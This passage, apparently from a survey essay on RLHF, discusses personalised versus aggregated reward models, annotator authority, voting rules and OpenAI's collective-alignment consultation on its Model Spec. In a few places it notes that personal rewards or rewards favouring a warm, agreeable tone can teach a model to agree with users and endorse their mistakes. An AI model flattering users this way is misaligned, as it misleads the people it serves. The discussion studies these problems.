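Testing personal rewards is harder because, as Bose and colleagues point out, researchers can't ask the people in an old dataset about new responses and so rely on AI judges, which have usually learned from a single reward. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a set of test pairs based on individual users' criteria, still describes evaluating personal rewards as an open challenge.

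### The argument for personal preferences

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should stop combining preferences wherever they can. The argument has six premises:

1. Many disagreements are legitimate differences in what helps people. One reader wants formal notation and another wants an analogy.
2. No way of combining preferences is neutral between values.
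3. A model trained on combined preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist, and it fits people with several unusual preferences especially badly.
4. Personalisation would help those people without making anyone else worse off.
5. It is affordable, because one graphics processor can serve thousands of small add-ons and a few examples per person are enough.
6. Its dangers are manageable if safety and factual accuracy stay the same for everyone.

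Length, detail and formatting were among the most common causes of disagreement between annotators, which supports the first premise. Gârbacea bases the second on Arrow's theorem, but accepts that its conditions don't carry over directly to reward models. The strongest part of the case is that the theorem doesn't apply if each person can have a different response, because no preferences then need to be combined.

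The third premise holds whichever side wins, because the other side gets a response it likes less. Gârbacea writes as if the premise depends on the majority always winning, but in the lending example the fitted reward is higher for the response the 40 prefer, so the 60 lose.

The fourth and sixth premises carry most of the weight, and the fifth depends on how much a few examples can reveal.

### Sparse data

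Four two-choice questions can distinguish at most 16 kinds of user. People also want different things at different times, such as a short answer when fixing a program and a long one when learning to write it. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises existing methods for representing each person by a single best guess without measuring how uncertain that guess is.

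Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe a trade-off between personal and shared rewards. A personal reward fits the individual but is learned from little data, while a reward for a cluster of similar people has more data but fits each of them less well. Gârbacea suggests a model should ask the user when it is unsure, which works better for tone than for moral outlook.

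### Reinforcing existing views

A reward learned from someone's past choices favours responses like the ones they chose before. If a person likes being agreed with, a personal reward can learn to agree with them, with no other annotators' choices to offset this. Gârbacea acknowledges the danger of filter bubbles, and of models that gradually steer people's preferences in profitable directions, but replies that shared models also narrow opinion, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

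The point about uniformity is fair, but it doesn't answer the worry about manipulation. Gârbacea calls homogenisation "also a form of manipulation", yet a model that gives everyone the same bland answer isn't exploiting what it knows about one person's weaknesses. Gârbacea proposes satisfying people's preferences only within limits that keep them exposed to other views. Somebody then has to decide how much exposure is enough, including for people who want none.

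### Responses that affect other people

The fourth premise holds only if a response affects nobody but its reader. Gârbacea therefore divides behaviour into three categories. Developers can freely personalise style, tone and level of detail. Value-laden topics need safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could harm third parties must stay the same for everyone.

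The lending question doesn't fit neatly into any of them. It looks like a request for personal advice, but the sibling has a lot at stake, and the user's reward doesn't count the sibling's preferences. And if the 40 annotators object to a machine judging any family's affairs, they won't be satisfied by getting the overview themselves while everyone else gets the recommendation.

### Where a single rule returns

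A new user has no history, so the model needs a default. The developer can base it on the average user, the largest group or a neutral answer, and each choice combines people's preferences differently. The default also matters for people who don't want a chatbot to store their preferences.

The limits on personalisation also apply to everyone, and people disagree about where to set them. Gârbacea wants to set them through open deliberation, as legal systems make rules for people with different values. People would then disagree about the limits instead of individual responses.

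The methods also give groups different amounts of influence. MaxMin-RLHF gives each group the same protection whatever its size, while a calibrated panel weights each viewpoint to reflect its share of the votes. Groupwise learning holds each group to its own standard, but only if the developer has listed that group in advance. Personal rewards can express only the tastes that the base rewards capture, so a taste shared by none of the people who supply the comparisons won't appear in anyone's reward. For this reason, Park and colleagues assume that these people differ in every way that matters. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) also examines when a population is varied enough.

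Some researchers deliberately combine the rewards again. Park and colleagues offer rules for merging personal rewards into one, for developers who can deploy only one model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns personal rewards with the method of Bose and colleagues, then uses them to represent potential members of a jury. In their overview of work at Carnegie Mellon, Shapira and colleagues describe preparing a small portfolio of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for each of a wide range of welfare rules. Decision-makers can then compare the results before choosing a rule.

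## What authority the combined judgment has

Choosing a rule settles which response gets the higher reward. It doesn't follow that the model ought to give that response. Halpern and colleagues describe the learned objective as an "aggregate determination of what the model should prefer". A model prefers a response only in the sense that training has made the response more likely, but "should" could mean any of three things:

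| Claim about the favoured response | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Prediction: people would choose it | The reward model is accurate about the people in question |
| Evidence: it is probably the right response | There is a right response, and the annotators can recognise it |
| Decision: people have settled on it | The procedure was fair, and the people it binds gave it a mandate |

Even the prediction can be wrong, as it is for every pair in the lending example.

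Coyne draws similar distinctions and calls the last kind of claim authority. A developer who finds better evidence can overrule annotators who only supply evidence. If the annotators have authority, their answers count because of who they are, and the developer has a reason to follow those answers even while thinking the annotators chose badly.

Annotators don't gain that kind of authority just by taking the job. Coyne thinks a group of them could have it, acting as a "mini-legislature", if its members were a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agreed to be bound by their decisions. Some object that annotators answer to the company, and Coyne replies that governments also set up agencies and let them act independently. But a government delegates power that voters gave it, whereas a company can delegate only control of its product. Any further authority has to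 come from how well the group represents the public.

Because OpenAI screened annotators for agreement with its researchers, the annotators' combined judgment would lack the independence that authority requires. Coyne also warns about companies that present their own choices as the public's. Such a company then seems less responsible for any harm, even though it kept control.

### A medical question, a question of style and a political question

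Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is safe to take in a day. One response gives the correct limit. The other gives twice that amount but sounds more confident, and 70 of 100 annotators prefer it. The reward model can predict that split accurately, but training on it would still be dangerous. The vote is evidence about the safe dose only to the extent that the annotators know medicine, which is why Coyne would choose annotators for their expertise on questions like this. Even if the vote gave the annotators authority over how the model behaves, it could not make the double dose safe. People could properly vote on a related question, such as whether the model should give the figure to someone who sounds distressed, because that involves weighing the usefulness of information against the risk of harm.

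On matters of style, the combined judgment's authority rests almost entirely on how well it predicts what users like. If 60% of users prefer a neutral tone to an excited one, a company that wants to please most of its users should use the neutral tone. There is no further fact about the correct tone for annotators to detect. Coyne argues that the company doesn't need a mandate either, since it owns the product and outsiders have no standing in the matter. That seems right for exclamation marks, but it is less convincing when the manner of an answer affects what people believe, as when annotators reward a warm, agreeable tone and the model learns to endorse users' mistakes.

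Coyne's political example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The example combines a question of fact with one about the model's conduct. Joe Biden won, and a majority that chose another answer would be mistaken. But Coyne thinks the public should have binding input on whether the model should answer or stay out of the dispute.

A question such as whether a country should admit more immigrants is harder still. The prediction depends on whom the developer asks. People disagree about whether there is a right answer, and there is no agreed test of who is good at finding it. Someone therefore has to decide what the model says, and it is unclear who that should be. A representative sample of Americans has no obvious authority to decide what the model tells people in Brazil. Coyne notes that people often think majority rule binds the losing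 side, particularly when the losers have a chance of winning on other issues. But a minority with unusual views on many subjects might lose on nearly every prompt.

### From "people prefer it" to "the model should prefer it"

Few projects say which of these claims they are making. The reasoning that takes a developer from annotators' choices to the model's behaviour seems to be this:

1. Annotators' choices show what they prefer.
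2. What they prefer shows what they value.
3. The annotators stand in for everyone the model affects.
4. The fitted reward combines their preferences in an acceptable way.
5. A model should do what the combined preferences of the people it affects favour.
6. Therefore, the model should favour the response with the highest reward.

The way developers recruit annotators casts doubt on the third step, and the behaviour of Borda's rule casts doubt on the fourth. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenge the other steps in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, where they call the view they oppose "preferentist".

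Annotators mostly aren't reporting what they would like for themselves. A developer asks which response is more helpful or less harmful, and the annotator applies that standard, much as a dog show judge can pick the best poodle without wanting one. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes many preference datasets as full of largely nonsensical conversations, in which annotators pick the less absurd of two unrealistic responses. Where that is true, the choices are weak evidence of what anyone wants from an assistant.

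The step from preferences to values also fails because, as *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) observes, a preference ordering doesn't record why someone holds it. In the lending example, 40 annotators put the recommendation last because they think a machine shouldn't judge a family's affairs. Someone who thought that loans between relatives always end badly might rank the three responses the same way. The labels would be identical, but only the first objection also applies to advice about a divorce. A reward model trained on the labels has to generalise without information about which objection produced them.

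Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that this doesn't always produce a ranking. Someone may be unable to compare two options, yet a forced choice still yields a winner. People also change their preferences over time and adapt them to what is available, so it is unclear which preferences the model should satisfy.

Suppose the developer has measured everyone's preferences perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Combining their answers may be a good way to learn what would please them, but it leaves out what the stories' writers are owed. The same users might answer differently if asked what would be best overall. And if most annotators fail to notice antisemitic tropes, training on a faithful summary of their judgments produces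 a model that repeats those tropes.

Harsanyi's theorem, under which a group's values must be a weighted sum of its members' values, could be used to defend the last step, but it applies most naturally to preferences about one's own welfare. A judgment that one response is less toxic than another is not a preference of that kind, and adding up such judgments doesn't measure anybody's welfare.

A more modest version of the argument, which gives up the idea that a high reward makes a response right, escapes most of these objections. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a procedure for making decisions from the standard that makes a decision right. A developer might combine preferences because doing so usually comes closer to some standard, such as welfare or fairness, than the available alternatives. The developer would then have a reason to use the reward, but also a reason to depart from it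 wherever another method did better by the same standard.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still use preferences as data, but the target would be standards appropriate to the model's role, negotiated by the people it affects. They think RLHF already does something like this when annotators judge responses by written criteria, and that developers misleadingly describe it as satisfying preferences.

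For a general-purpose chatbot, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it may not know what the user wants, respects the user's values and avoids harming others. When options can't be compared, the assistant helps the user make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which is better.

This ideal seems to favour the overview in the lending question. But the 60 annotators who want a recommendation could reply that a good adviser gives advice when asked. They and the other 40 would still disagree, now about what a good assistant is.

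Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society will have to settle the standards collectively. They expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome, which is plausible for norms such as not helping users hurt others. Where there is no actual agreement, they suggest using the norms people *would* agree to. This avoids much negotiation, but somebody has to judge what the two camps would accept, and that guess has less authority than an agreement people actually made.

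They also argue that optimising the preferences of all humanity is computationally intractable and that no developer has an incentive to try. These are good reasons to distrust a plan for one AI system to run the world on everyone's behalf, but they are much less relevant to training a chatbot on the labels of a few hundred people.

### Fair treatment of claims

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that theorists' central task is to find fair principles for AI, which people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle* (2025), develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims, where the target is a set of principles that results from a fair process. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes such principles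 as mapping out what each party can legitimately claim. Gabriel and Keeling reject two familiar goals, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, because they think both leave too much undecided and neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects.

In the lending example, the sibling's interests affect the reward only if annotators happen to think of them. Under Gabriel and Keeling's approach, the developer would have to ask whether the model's way of answering could be justified to the sibling as well as to the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest giving copyright holders a veto over the copying of their work, regardless of what the majority would enjoy.

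Claims can therefore limit what a majority is allowed to decide, but it is less clear that they can replace voting. The participants in a fair process will disagree about the principles, and the process has to end somehow. A vote requires a voting rule, and the result of a negotiation depends partly on what would happen if the talks failed.

### Keeping the vote and choosing the rule openly

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson from the same problems. They would go on combining people's judgments, but would have developers choose the rule deliberately and state it. They illustrate why with 23 voters and three options, called X, Y and Z here:

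| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | X over Y over Z |
| 4 | X over Z over Y |
| 9 | Y over Z over X |
| 4 | Z over X over Y |
| 2 | Z over Y over X |

Borda's rule elects Z, with 25 points to 24 for Y and 20 for X. Instant runoff removes Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. The majorities form a cycle, which a rule called ranked pairs breaks by ignoring the narrowest majority, X's win over Y, so Y is elected. These three well-known rules therefore produce different winners from the same ballots, and a developer chooses a rule even if they never think about which one to use.

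Conitzer and colleagues suggest two ways to make the choice explicit during training. In one, several annotators rank the responses to each prompt as a jury. The developer combines their rankings with a stated rule and trains the reward model on the result. In the other, a model learns to predict ratings from an annotator's characteristics. The developer uses it to simulate ratings from a sample representative of everyone the system will affect, then combines them with a stated formula. Either way, critics can see the rule and argue for a different one.

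They expect the result to be fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted. The accuracy depends on the annotators being good judges. Wider acceptance would bring the developer closer to a mandate, but publishing a rule only lets people object to it, without giving them any power to change it.

Openness also doesn't determine which rule to choose. Dai and Fleisig stress that the properties we want from a voting rule depend on what the decision is about. Giving experienced annotators extra weight seems sensible for the painkiller question but hard to defend for immigration. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether the democratic norm of equal votes should apply to AI.

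### Asking the public about written principles

If annotators lack a mandate, a company could seek one from the public by letting the people affected decide what AI is aligned with. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Baum and Steingrüber (2025) contrast this approach with deferring to experts on moral questions.

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues published an early attempt, Collective Constitutional AI, in 2024. In the original Constitutional AI, the developer wrote the principles that the AI judge applies, but in the collective version they come from an outside group chosen for features such as its representativeness. Coyne concludes that the AI judge then extends that group's judgment instead of the developer's.

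OpenAI used a different method for its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and explained the rankings, but didn't review the Model Spec itself. Three of the four responses were written to reflect different opinions about how to answer.

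To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the document. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that the document can be read in many ways and that the model had already trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced its reading. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that earlier training rather than from the text.

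OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In one, a reasoning model wrote amendments and kept those that brought the AI's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a model checked them against the participants' written explanations. The researcher noticed some points the automated method missed, including that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

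The proposals went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience. Despite substantial support among participants, it declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. It also postponed a popular proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults.

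OpenAI kept the power to decide on that proposal, and later changed course twice without asking the participants again. In October 2025, it said it would allow erotica after all, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered critics by saying that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Fortune*. By March 2026, it had abandoned the plan. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) quotes one analyst on growing public pressure over child safety and mental health, and a law scholar who saw "a pure business decision".

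OpenAI had reasons to overrule the participants. The reviewers were thinking about what happens when millions of people get the same service, which a person ranking four responses on a screen isn't doing. The exercise is best understood as a consultation that gave the company evidence about people's preferences, which it weighed against other things. For it to count as a decision by the public, participants would at least have had to see and approve the final wording, and OpenAI says it didn't check the final proposals with them.

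OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback. In a later study on the same prompts, it set the rankings aside and concentrated on criteria for judging responses, which preserve some of the reasons that rankings leave out, and on people's ratings of those criteria.

### When principles conflict

Even principles with a public mandate wouldn't determine what a model should do in every case. The publicly written principles that Buyl and colleagues tested sometimes favoured different responses, and someone has to resolve such conflicts.

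In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares a model in this position to a judge. Statutes and earlier cases often support more than one ruling, and the judge then has to weigh competing interests. The people who wrote the law don't control that weighing. In Constitutional AI, the AI judge does much of it.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the principles as voters. Annotators would rate how well each response satisfies each principle on a fixed list. The system would learn a separate score for each principle, and then learn how to combine the scores. This would make the weight given to each principle visible, but the method doesn't determine what those weights should be.

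Two principles can replace the 100 people in the lending example. Ranking the three responses by frankness gives the 60 annotators' order, and ranking them by restraint in family matters gives the other 40's order. If frankness has 60% of the weight, a weighted majority vote and Borda's rule again pick different responses. The developer must still choose between the rules, and now must also set the weights.

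Coyne recommends collecting judgments about different qualities separately, with different annotators and instructions for each, and accepts that this leaves the weights open. Coyne would then ask again whether the weights should be settled by the developer's own judgment, by evidence, or by people with the authority to decide. It is hard to see what evidence could settle the weight of frankness against restraint. A survey in which 90% of people endorsed each principle wouldn't help, because the weights depend on how much of one principle people would give up for the other. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants never had to make that trade.
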